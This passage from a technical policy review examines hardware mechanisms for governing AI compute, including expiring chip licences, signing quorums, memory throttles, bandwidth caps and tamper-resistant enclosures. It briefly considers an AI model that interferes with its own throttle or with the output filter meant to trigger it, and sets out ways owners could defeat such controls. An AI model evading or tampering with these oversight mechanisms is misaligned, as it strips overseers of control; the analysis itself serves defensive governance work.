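The embedded version removes that power by hardwiring the authoriser's public key into every security block, so that no update can change it. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, which is most of a block's 40,000 transistors. Still, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

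The logic that a block controls can be very simple, such as the switch that sends a packet of data left or right according to the first digit of its address. An attacker has to bypass most of the blocks without damaging that logic, whereas altering one firmware file would defeat the 2024 version. Petrie also suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some blocks with different cryptography and some with none, so that a single flaw does not compromise them all.

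The embedded version would take much longer. Petrie's 2024 paper estimates that a hardware-based system is two to four years away, so it proposes starting with firmware and moving to hardware later, keeping the same licence format and approval process. This sequence is sensible as long as nobody treats the firmware version as secure against an owner with a laboratory.

### The chance of reusing an old licence

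The embedded version relies on random nonces to prevent reuse. An owner might save old licences in the hope that a block will one day generate the same nonce again. A nonce has 128 binary digits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. To estimate how many old licences there could be, Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use. His footnote gives the total as about 36 trillion, but the factors multiply to a tenth of that:

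10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

The printed total would be right if each chip had 10,000 blocks. With 3.65 trillion old licences, the chance that a new nonce matches one of them is 3.65 × 10¹² divided by 3.4 × 10³⁸, or about 1 in 10²⁶, while Petrie gives 1 in 10²⁵. The correction makes no practical difference, because even if all one billion blocks generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match would be about two in a billion.

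Poor randomness is a more realistic danger. If an owner could interfere with the generator so that only 40 of the 128 digits were unpredictable, there would be about a trillion possible nonces, fewer than the number of licences already issued. Petrie proposes combining several independent sources of randomness to prevent this. He also proposes some blocks that need no randomness because they build their nonces from an identity number and a counter.

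Under the same assumptions, the authoriser would sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Ordinary servers could manage that, but no official would look at individual licences. People would decide which owners and chips qualify, and a program would sign the licences.

### How long a licence should last

A diverted chip can run at most until its allowance is gone. If *N* chips each perform *r* operations a second and a full licence lasts *L* seconds at that speed, the most they can do after the authoriser stops renewing is:

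*N* × *r* × *L*

If the allowance counts operations, running the chips more slowly would make the licence last longer but would not add to this total. Short licences therefore limit the damage from diversion, but they also give honest owners less time to get a problem with the licensing system fixed before their licences run out.

The table shows both effects for 10,000 diverted chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and compares their output with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column assumes that honest owners' licences expire at evenly spread times and that these owners renew only when they have to.

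| Length of a full licence | Most that 10,000 diverted chips could do | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP | Honest owners' chips stopped by the end of a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2% | All |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 24% | 43% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 104% | 10% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 311% | 3% |

Owners could protect themselves against outages by renewing early, but dishonest owners could build up the same reserve. Petrie's two licences a day would correspond to the top row. Elsewhere in the paper, he recommends licences that last for days, to give people time to restore a broken connection, and suggests satellite links or couriers with storage devices as a fallback. On these figures, a one-week licence looks like a reasonable compromise for a diversion of this size, but not for one of 100,000 chips, which could pass the EU threshold in about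 three days.

In the embedded version, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that someone unplugs and ships abroad arrives with nothing left. The figures for diversion apply to chips that stay switched on, for example when a customer turns out to be a front company or a government seizes a data centre. The reset also affects honest owners, because if their building loses power while the licensing service is down, all its chips stay off until the service returns, however long their licences were.

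A different weakness of the firmware version is that a customer who expected to lose access could stockpile licences in advance. Switching off the chip destroys what remains of the current licence, but unused licences are files that the owner can keep. Petrie proposes that regulators demand an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

### Dividing the key among several signatories

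If there is only one authoriser, anyone who steals its secret key can issue unlimited licences. Petrie therefore suggests a quorum, in which a chip accepts a licence only if at least *m* of *n* recognised authorisers have signed it, and mentions two-thirds as a possible fraction. Raising *m* makes licences harder to forge but lets a smaller group of authorisers block them. With six authorisers and a requirement of four signatures, a thief would need four keys. Chips could still be licensed if two authorisers dropped out, but three could stop every chip by refusing to sign.

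Several authors would use the same method to control individual training runs. Ansari describes proposals under which a large run could begin only after every required party had signed an approval, much like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a prototype. The open problems include who the signatories should be, how they would keep their keys and how much this would delay a run.

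A quorum could also impose a pause on AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the tools for a global "Compute Pause Button", which would stop training above a set amount of computation. Signatories would start the pause by no longer signing licences, but it would take full effect only when the last licences expired. With 90-day licences, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before then, 30 times the EU threshold.

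Such a pause would also be indiscriminate. A plain operating licence covers whatever the chip does, so withholding it would stop a hospital's diagnostic software along with a dangerous training run. Petrie raises the possibility of licences for particular models or approved workloads, but leaves it to future work. Until someone designs them, a licensing body that wanted to stop one kind of training would have to cut off particular owners without being sure it had identified the right ones.

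### When a signatory refuses or disappears

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine refusal to renew most closely. They consider an agreement in which guarantee processors enforce shared rules on AI chips, and major states have to approve every change. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. If approval had to be unanimous, a single state could let the rules lapse and lock every chip in the system, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. The worst case is a state that has secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

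Aarne and Petrie propose requiring unanimity for new rules but letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing ones. A state that refused to sign could then block new rules but could not shut anything down. But if one state's signature were enough for an extension, that state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but brings back the threat of a lockout. In an agreement among three blocs, any two could block a majority and make demands of the third.

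Remote attestation could show which rules a chip is running, but a government could claim that the chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a state could not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. They add that some people might welcome the veto, believing that AI development affects everyone and should need every major party's consent. That argument is easier to accept for research chips than for chips that run essential services, and Aarne and Petrie suggest the veto might cover only research chips.

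A signatory can also disappear if a government falls, an agency closes or someone destroys a key. A quorum can absorb some losses, but Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of joint control. The problem is worse in the embedded version, because the public keys are part of the silicon and nobody can appoint a replacement on existing chips. If two of six authorisers disappeared for good under a four-signature rule, each of the remaining four would have a veto for as long as those chips lasted. Firmware can accept a new authoriser's key, but only because the manufacturer can change the list, which also leaves the list open to tampering.

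### The dispute over remote disablement

Nvidia opposes any remote off switch for its chips. In August 2025, the company said, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and called such features dangerous vulnerabilities (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The bill then before Congress required only location checks. Some policy experts objected even to those, partly because the checks might lead to more intrusive controls on the chip, and Foster's new plan suggests that this prediction was reasonable.

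The security objection is strongest against a chip that obeys a stop command, because anyone who learned the command could use it. Expiring licences have no such command, so someone who steals the signing key can keep chips running but cannot stop them. An attacker who wanted to stop them would have to destroy every copy of the key or cut off renewals until the licences ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups of the keys in several regions, storage in specialised security hardware and separate keys for different batches of chips. These measures would help, but an authoriser serving a million chips would still be an obvious target. With 12-hour licences, an attacker who flooded its servers for a day could stop every chip. A fault in the security blocks could also stop them all.

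Ansari thinks the main objection is political. Whoever issues licences can withdraw them in an unrelated dispute, and many states would refuse to depend on another country's permission to run their computers. Ansari adds that people have proposed sharing this power among countries, but nobody has designed an arrangement in detail.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could keep a chip running. The chip would stop only if all of them refused, so no country could shut down another's chips on its own. But the restraint would be only as strict as its most lenient signatory. If China were on the list, a chip smuggled into China could run on a Chinese licence, and the system would be useless for enforcing American export controls. Enforcing those controls requires a licence issuer that the buyer cannot replace, but buyers fear depending on such an issuer.

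Other replies would limit what the issuer can take away. Aarne and Petrie propose always letting chips run small workloads, or models that some authority has already approved as safe. A chip could also stop working unless it was near an authorised landmark server, which would let the server's owner restrict locations without singling out individual chips. RAND's version of offline licensing would leave an unlicensed chip running at 1% of its normal performance. All of these would make losing a licence less damaging, but they would do little to reassure a government whose frontier developers had just lost the use of their chips.

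Aarne and Petrie themselves have doubts about using locked chips for enforcement. They think states would probably find an agreement more stable if the chips only verified compliance and could not disable anything, as long as verification was enough to deal with the risks. If one side broke a verification-only agreement, the other could respond at once, whereas with locked chips, a state that had secretly learned to break its own locks could gain a long lead while its rivals worked out how to break theirs. They still see a use for operating licences when a government reports that chips are missing. Refusing to license those chips would reassure other states, because the chips would be useless to anyone who had actually kept them.

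### Foster's plan for 2027

Foster has wanted licensing since before Congress took up the Chip Security Act. In 2025 he told Reuters that he would introduce a bill to track chips after sale and to stop them from booting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Act covers only tracking, and according to Infobae his licensing bill would return to the boot restriction in 2027.

Foster also said a scandal over Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for checking where chips are. Megaspeed is a Singapore company and Nvidia customer that American prosecutors are investigating over alleged smuggling to China. Support for location checks may not extend to a power to turn chips off, which Nvidia has already attacked and which would worry its foreign customers more.

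His outline leaves open who would issue the licences that each chip must verify, and how long they would last. If a licence never expired, a chip that passed the check before being smuggled might still pass it afterwards. The bill would also have to deal with chips that are already abroad. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the owners of these chips to install licensing firmware or, failing that, make the update a condition of favourable treatment in future export applications. Manufacturers could also make the warranty conditional on the update. These incentives would work on a cloud company that expects to buy more chips, but would do little to influence a smuggler who already has enough.

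## Shutdown, throttling and bandwidth caps

When a licence expires or a cloud provider catches a customer breaking the rules, an actuator has to carry out the restriction. People will want to be surer before they act if a false alarm would do more damage. The bluntest actuators shut off a customer's account or a whole chip, while others only slow the chip down. A cap on the bandwidth between chips leaves each chip at full speed but limits how many can work together on one job.

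| Actuator | What it singles out | How soon it acts | What else it disturbs | If the control system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account suspension | One customer | When the provider decides | All the customer's other work | Fail-open: the customer carries on |
| Full chip halt | One chip | When the licence runs out | Every program on the chip | Fail-closed |
| Fallback to 1% of performance | One chip | When the licence runs out | Every program, though small jobs can continue | Fail-closed, except for the last 1% |
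| Graded throttling | AI work, and one phase of it at a time | Microseconds after the trigger, in simulation | Some programs that use memory in a similar way | Fail-open if it waits for a command |
| Cap on links between chips | Jobs that spread over many chips | Always in force | Large scientific simulations | Stays in force until someone changes the wiring or settings |

### Stopping a customer or a chip

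Cloud companies already routinely suspend accounts, which stops everything the suspended customer runs but doesn't affect other customers. Ansari notes that they can also reduce the number of accelerators a customer gets or refuse to deploy an unlicensed model, both of which are milder than suspension.

When Petrie's security blocks shut off the logic they control, the chip develops faults and can't do any useful work. Operators therefore can't easily evade a halt by disguising a job as something else, but a mistaken halt also stops all legitimate work on the chip.

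RAND's scheme is slightly less restrictive, leaving an unlicensed chip with 1% of its normal performance. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra features on processors customers already own. The comparison suggests that manufacturers could build such a lock, but not that the lock would withstand tampering by a smuggler with access to a laboratory.

Throttling chips to 1% of full speed is almost as bad for a developer of frontier models as shutting them down. Ten thousand H100s that could reach the EU's compute threshold in about 29 days at full speed would need nearly eight years at 1%. An honest owner whose renewal is late might still be able to save unfinished work and run diagnostics. But a hospital program that normally answers in one minute could take 100 minutes, so the fallback does not protect essential services.

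### A throttle inside the memory system

Engineers at Princeton University have designed a throttle that slows a chip by degrees and mostly affects AI work. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that a complete shutdown suits only a threat that is both certain and severe, and that people often can't tell what an AI model intends. A partial slowdown would let people act on weaker evidence and give them time to investigate. Because the adversary may be a model that can run code and change settings on its own machine, Ma and Forzani place the controls in circuitry that software can neither see nor change.

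The controls restrict memory, and their effect depends on which phase a language model is in. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and the chip performs many calculations on each piece of data it fetches. In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip then performs few calculations on each piece of data and spends much of its time waiting for memory.

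Ma and Forzani tested ten possible controls on a simulated Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, and selected four. Three act on the L2 cache, a store on the chip that all the cores share and can access faster than main memory. The fourth acts on a smaller store inside each core, called shared memory. The table shows what happened when they cut each resource to an eighth, or made the L2 delay eight times as long.

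| Control | Fall in prefill speed | Fall in decode speed | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 cycles |
| Fewer L2 responses per second | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Fewer ports into shared memory | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | Not shown |

An 80% fall in speed makes the work take five times as long. A longer L2 delay slows decode because the chip has little else to do while it waits. It hardly affects prefill, where the chip has plenty of other calculations to do. A smaller cache does slow prefill, which reuses the same data, because the chip has to keep fetching that data from the slower main memory. To slow both phases by a similar amount, an operator would have to combine the L2 delay with one of the other controls.

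The circuits change setting in a single clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle at its new level. It settles most slowly when the cache is shrunk, because data already in the closed part stays usable until new data replaces it. This takes 80,000 cycles, which Ma and Forzani convert to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds. They show no settling time for the L2 delay because their measure, instructions per cycle, does not capture that slowdown properly.

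The four controls would require little added hardware. Each of the three L2 controls needs about 5,000 to 11,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, and the shared-memory control needs none. All four adapt existing designs from other processors.

Ma and Forzani tested the throttle's side effects on six programs unrelated to language models, from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The L2 controls slowed these far less than they slowed the language model. The shared-memory control also slowed one scientific simulation that relies on the same memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, the obvious alternative, slowed nearly everything. The results are encouraging, but the six programs were standard samples with default settings, and a weather service's software might slow down more. The controls also respond to how a program uses memory, not its purpose, so they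 would slow a harmless chatbot as much as a dangerous model.

### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody has built the throttle into a real chip. Ma and Forzani expect the same trends on newer hardware because that hardware depends on memory in much the same way, though the exact figures may change. They estimated the effect on three complete models in use by adding up the main calculations, and found the same pattern. They did not simulate training, although it resembles prefill in some ways.

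The 80% fall in decode speed may also be smaller under other conditions. The L2 delay worked best on small batches and lost its advantage over the other controls somewhere between 512 and 1,024 rows of data at a time. A busy server that answers many users together might therefore slow down less. Attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text, was much less sensitive to the delay than the rest of decode. It took up little time in the simulation, where the text was at most 4,096 tokens long, but its share of decode time grows with the length of the text. Agents that work through long documents could therefore lose less than 80% of their speed.

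A model could try to rewrite its own code to suit the reduced memory. Ma and Forzani reply that the programs they simulated already adapt well, so rewriting them would gain little. If the model switched to a smaller, weaker model to regain speed, they would count that as a success for throttling. They do not address owners with spare chips, who could use five throttled chips to roughly match one at full speed on work that divides easily.

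Their largest assumption is that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, not even a human adversary who has physical access to the chip. This assumption excludes the laboratory attacks that Ansari expects from states.

They also leave open who would trigger the throttle and on what evidence. A detector on the chip could trigger it, but this would require better methods for reading a model's intentions from its internal workings. A signed command from a trusted authority could also trigger it. A filter on the model's outputs might supply the evidence, but a model with enough access to the machine could interfere with the filter.

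An adversary can block a signed command to slow down, which is the weakness Petrie saw in stop commands. Designers could instead make full speed depend on a current licence. The throttle would then fail closed, like RAND's fallback, but a missed renewal could leave the chip at a fifth of its speed instead of a hundredth. That seems sensible for chips that run essential services. It would be too weak for smuggled chips, because a smuggler would still have a useful machine.

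### Fixed sets of chips

A regulator could also restrict the links between chips, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. In the usual method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different examples. After every step they combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each of the model's parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a set of gradients is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A finished model that answers questions only has to send out text, at about four bytes a token.

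The "fixed set" design takes advantage of this difference. Ansari describes RAND's version, in which chips communicate quickly within an authorised group, called a pod, and slowly with everything outside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside link that can carry text but not gradients. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and would not require inspectors to see the owner's code, though inspectors would need physical access to the machines.

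One proposal caps bandwidth outside the pod at 1 GB a second. Ansari traces it to the Bureau of Industry and Security's request for comment on its export rule of October 2023. In that rule, the bureau stopped using the speed of a chip's links to decide which chips to restrict, and added a test of computing performance relative to chip size. The cap would therefore have brought back a limit on link speed, this time to restrict how owners connect their chips.

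If a pod of 128 chips shared one link capped at 1 GB a second, sending 140 GB of gradients would take 140 seconds, compared with about three seconds over the 400-gigabit connections standard in data centres. If the groups had to do this after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. If the cap applied to each chip separately, the chips could divide the gradients among them and finish in little more than a second. A rule would therefore have to specify whether the cap applies to the whole pod or to each chip.

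A government could enforce the bandwidth cap from outside the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention low-capacity cables and physical separation between pods, with cameras and cable inspections to check that nobody has rewired them. They cite an estimate from Scher and Thiergart that such measures could be ready in less than a year. Limits inside the chip would be harder to remove but would probably take manufacturers several years. Ansari rates the chip-level version as speculative and found no quantitative study of what cap would stop frontier training without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

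### Training with less communication

The cap relies on training needing far more communication than ordinary use, but researchers have been reducing that need. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then exchange their changes, average them and continue from the result. If they exchange once every 50 steps, they send about a fiftieth as much data as they would by exchanging after every step.

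The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the average a worse model. Results in 2025 suggested that this loss of quality could be small. DeepMind reported performance comparable to ordinary training with a hundredth of the link speed, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. In one version, the groups exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training as they do so. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of what the technique means for governance, adds that the method works better as models get larger and in some settings outperforms ordinary training. This is a problem for the cap, which is meant to stop the largest models.

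*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters have been trained successfully with up to 500 times less communication. It also notes that researchers had mostly compared how well the models predicted text, and had done much less to test them on practical tasks after further training.

In 2026 the method was applied to larger models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed its exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality and spent 94.5% of its time computing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that lets chips in different regions exchange updates while they continue calculating, so they lose no computing time to the slower links. Unreliable connections remain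 a problem. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training can become unstable if groups ignore failed exchanges. It proposes letting them average with only some of the others, which makes failures less damaging but involves a trade-off between stability and keeping the chips busy.

Rahman concludes from a simulation that a developer could pass the EU's threshold using small clusters on household-speed connections, at about three times the cost of training in one place. Those connections carry 100 megabits a second, an eightieth of the proposed cap of 1 GB a second. The simulation extrapolates well beyond any published training run, so the cost is uncertain, but the gap is large enough that the cap no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

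Regulators could lower the cap. A limit of 1 megabyte a second for a whole pod would still carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, but loading a new 140 GB model would take 39 hours, and the pod would be nearly useless for video or large scientific datasets. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation. Rahman would have regulators register clusters by memory as well as speed, because a group of chips needs enough memory to hold its copy of the model however rarely it communicates.

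## Protecting the mechanism from the hardware's owner

Counters, licence checks and throttles depend on hardware that the restrained party may own. An owner can study its chips for years with nobody watching, destroy a few while learning how they work, and then apply that knowledge to the rest.

Engineers have mostly designed chip security to protect owners who want it from attacks by strangers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that with a restraint, the user may be the attacker. They add that some of the tools for attacking chips are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that photograph a chip's circuits and ion beams that alter them. Governments could hardly ban this equipment, because chip makers use similar equipment to find faults. Newer chips pack smaller parts under more layers of wiring,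 which makes it harder for an attacker to find a security circuit, but also harder for inspectors to find a circuit that an attacker has added.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who will cheat only if they can avoid detection, from overt ones, who will cheat even if detected. A company under domestic regulation is normally covert and has to limit the secret to a few trusted people, although dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in rigging the company's emissions tests. A state cheating on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists in secret, and one that had openly abandoned the treaty could assign thousands. An owner escaping a licensing scheme may also have to modify thousands or millions of chips, whereas a thief may need to break into only one device to steal a model. Making each break-in expensive is therefore a much better defence against the owner than against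 the thief.

### The flexHEG design

FlexHEG is the most detailed proposal for protecting a restraint from the chip's owner. David Dalrymple devised the concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it. The study's overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes putting the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can inspect traffic, encrypt outgoing data and sign statements about the chip's work.

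If sensors detect an intrusion, a tamper-response circuit erases the secret keys on both chips. Without the keys, an intruder can't forge signed statements, but the AI chip may still be able to calculate. The circuit can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This avoids one danger of a remote off switch, because an attacker would have to reach each enclosure to set off its response.

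The guarantee processor needs to be in the data path because an owner could feed false readings to a device that only monitored the path from outside. The computing power this requires depends on where in the path the processor sits. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. They favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which handles only traffic with the wider network and which data-centre operators can replace. However, work that stays within a group of neighbouring chips doesn't pass through the card, so the card would also have to read the chips' memory directly.

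The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it could check a small sample of the chip's calculations.

### From software to custom hardware

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add such a system, and the quicker ones offer less protection.

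| Version | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program on the server signs a record of the work | Outside companies can build it without the chip maker | The owner can run other software instead |
| Firmware | Processors already on the chip get new code | Harder to replace than software | Limited physical protection, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
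| Retrofitted hardware | The server gets a new network card or plug-in module, and an enclosure | Suits chips already in use | Easier to detach from the chip |
| Integrated hardware | The guarantee processor becomes part of the chip or its circuit board | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Takes years and does nothing for older chips |

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing the software version to provide a credible record of how a developer trained a model. The software can show what a machine did but cannot restrict what it does. A regulator could add that restriction by combining the software with licensing firmware and renewing each licence only after auditors had seen a record showing compliance.

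On Petrie and Aarne's timetable, even if a manufacturer had started work on integrated hardware when they published in April 2025, its new chips could not have replaced older ones in frontier development before the end of 2028. Only the other three versions could have met Petrie and Aarne's 2027 target. Petrie and colleagues accept that early systems might rely on locks, seals and cameras, with a makeshift response to tampering that wipes the memory a chip needs to start up.

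### Open designs and secret defences

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, because a government would not put a rival's secret device in its own data centres. They suggest building the guarantee processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust. Petrie and Aarne add that auditors could scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the published design. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that a backdoor in one could not decide the result. But they warn that one compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the chip.

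A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit than a circuit inside Nvidia's proprietary chip. But a smuggler could divert AI chips before anyone fitted the processor. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the first full account of flexHEG, suggests cryptographically pairing each AI chip with its own guarantee processor, so that the chip works only with that processor.

The case for publishing the design is weaker for the enclosure. The companies that sell the best enclosures publish little about their defences, probably because physical security depends on secrecy more than cryptography does. A published design would help auditors, but it would also help any laboratory trying to break in. In a treaty between rivals, publishing is probably worth the risk, since neither side would trust an enclosure it could not examine. A manufacturer enforcing export controls has less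 reason to publish, because the buyer has no say in the design.

### How an enclosure detects an intruder

The usual sensor is a mesh, a fine conductor that runs back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Another method sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect. Petrie and colleagues cite tests of a radio prototype that used only metal probes, so it is less clear how well the prototype would detect other tools. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and abnormal voltages or temperatures.

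These sensors need power even when the chip is in a warehouse. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or a continuous supply during shipping. In the interim report's design, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response. An attacker therefore can't disable the sensors by waiting for the battery to run down, but a flat battery could destroy an honest owner's chip.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) can protect a chip without needing a battery. It generates a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce, so the device doesn't have to store the key. The common kind measures memory cells inside a chip and doesn't protect the casing. An enclosure PUF measures the casing itself, for example the electrical properties of its mesh. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the right key. O'Gara and colleagues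 describe a version that generates its key at start-up and then uses the same circuitry to watch for intrusion.

Petrie and Aarne list two problems with using a PUF to disable a chip. Generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. The key also has to unlock something the chip cannot work without, such as its firmware. If all chips of one model used the same firmware, an employee who leaked an unencrypted copy could enable the owner to restore every chip whose enclosure the owner had broken.

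The alternative is to damage the chip itself. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through it, and engineers could add them to existing designs fairly easily. Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A manufacturer could scatter millions of them through a new chip so that closing them would make it useless, but could not add them after the chip was made. Petrie and Aarne also consider nanothermite, a thin reactive layer that would burn the chip's surface, but call it more experimental.

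### The precedent of hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a small, protected computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Banks, for example, use such modules to protect payments. FIPS 140-3, an American federal standard, sets four levels of security for cryptographic modules, with these main physical requirements:

- **Level 1:** ordinary production-quality components.
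- **Level 2:** seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that resist picking.
- **Level 3:** a strong enclosure, and circuitry that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door.
- **Level 4:** detection of penetration from any direction, immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM module. States may have broken the newer devices in secret. The 2024 interim report had called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, but by 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at a cost per device that was hard to estimate.

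These security modules are a good precedent for protecting keys but a weaker one for restraining an AI chip. A module defeats a thief by erasing the keys the thief wants. The owner of an AI chip wants its computing power, which remains unless the tamper response also disables the chip.

AI chips also give off much more heat than security modules. The interim report calculates how a 2 cm copper wall would cope with a chip that produced 700 watts from an area of 820 square millimetres. Heat flows through the wall at a rate proportional to the temperature difference across it, so the difference is:

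700 W × 0.02 m / (0.00082 m² × 401 W/m·°C) ≈ 43 °C

The constant 401 is copper's thermal conductivity. With the outside of the wall at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, which is manageable. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. If the area were the same, that would raise the temperature difference across the wall to 73 °C. Designers could instead run coolant through the wall, or blow air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. They would also have to recalibrate the tamper sensors for higher temperatures and make room for more connections.

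Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult, because technicians can't open them to replace a broken chip. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If 5% of chips failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only about one chance in 40 of getting through a year without a failure. Manufacturers could include spare chips, but a large enclosure would still let an intruder reach many chips with one break-in.

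O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each of 100,000 enclosures had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each year, the cluster would have about two false alarms a week. Erasing keys in response might only interrupt the work, but blowing fuses would destroy good chips. An owner would therefore want a less sensitive alarm when the response is permanent, although a more sensitive one is better at stopping intruders.

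### Attestation from the factory to the outsider

An enclosure protects the chip's keys, and attestation uses those keys to convince an outsider. The chain works roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. At start-up, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it.
3. The chip computes a hash of the firmware and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes.
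4. An outsider sends a nonce. The chip puts the nonce and the hashes in a report and signs it with its secret key, or with another key that the first one vouches for.
5. The outsider checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

On the H100, according to Ansari, a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor checks the report. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter this environment. The result therefore depends on the security of a second chip, often from another company. To cover a whole training job, software can also sign a record of the code and data it loads later, and an auditor can check the signatures against detailed logs.

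The first and last steps depend on the manufacturer, which could vouch for a key that belonged to no real chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, under an international agreement, every party monitoring production should publish its own table of chips and public keys. Anyone could then compare the tables, so no single party could change the record unnoticed.

Even with a perfect chain, a valid report identifies the firmware but does not show that it is free of flaws. The report covers one chip at one time, so it cannot rule out other work on other chips, or on the same chip after a restart with different software. It also can't show what the work is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches for software weaknesses, doing much the same computation whether its user means to repair or exploit them.

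Attestation has also been limited in scale. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, but as of April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing, the feature that provides attestation, worked only within a single server. Nvidia had suggested that it would extend the feature beyond that.

A valid signature does not prove that the hardware is intact, and researchers with physical access have defeated commercial attestation. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari, drawing on the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says that confidential computing products generally treat such attacks as out of scope. A regulator who wants to rely on attestation from the machine's owner therefore also needs an enclosure or regular inspections.

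### One boundary or thousands of circuits

Petrie's embedded security blocks spread the restraint across the chip, so no enclosure is needed. Ansari points out that each small block has to fit its own defences into very little circuitry, whereas a designer with one enclosure can concentrate the defences there.

The blocks also need no battery or airtight wall, don't get in the way of cooling or repairs, and avoid the risk of an oversensitive sensor destroying the chip. But a manufacturer has to build them in from the start, whereas an enclosure can go around an existing server. With the blocks, auditors would have to check circuits throughout a proprietary chip, while with an enclosure they can examine the guarantee processor separately.

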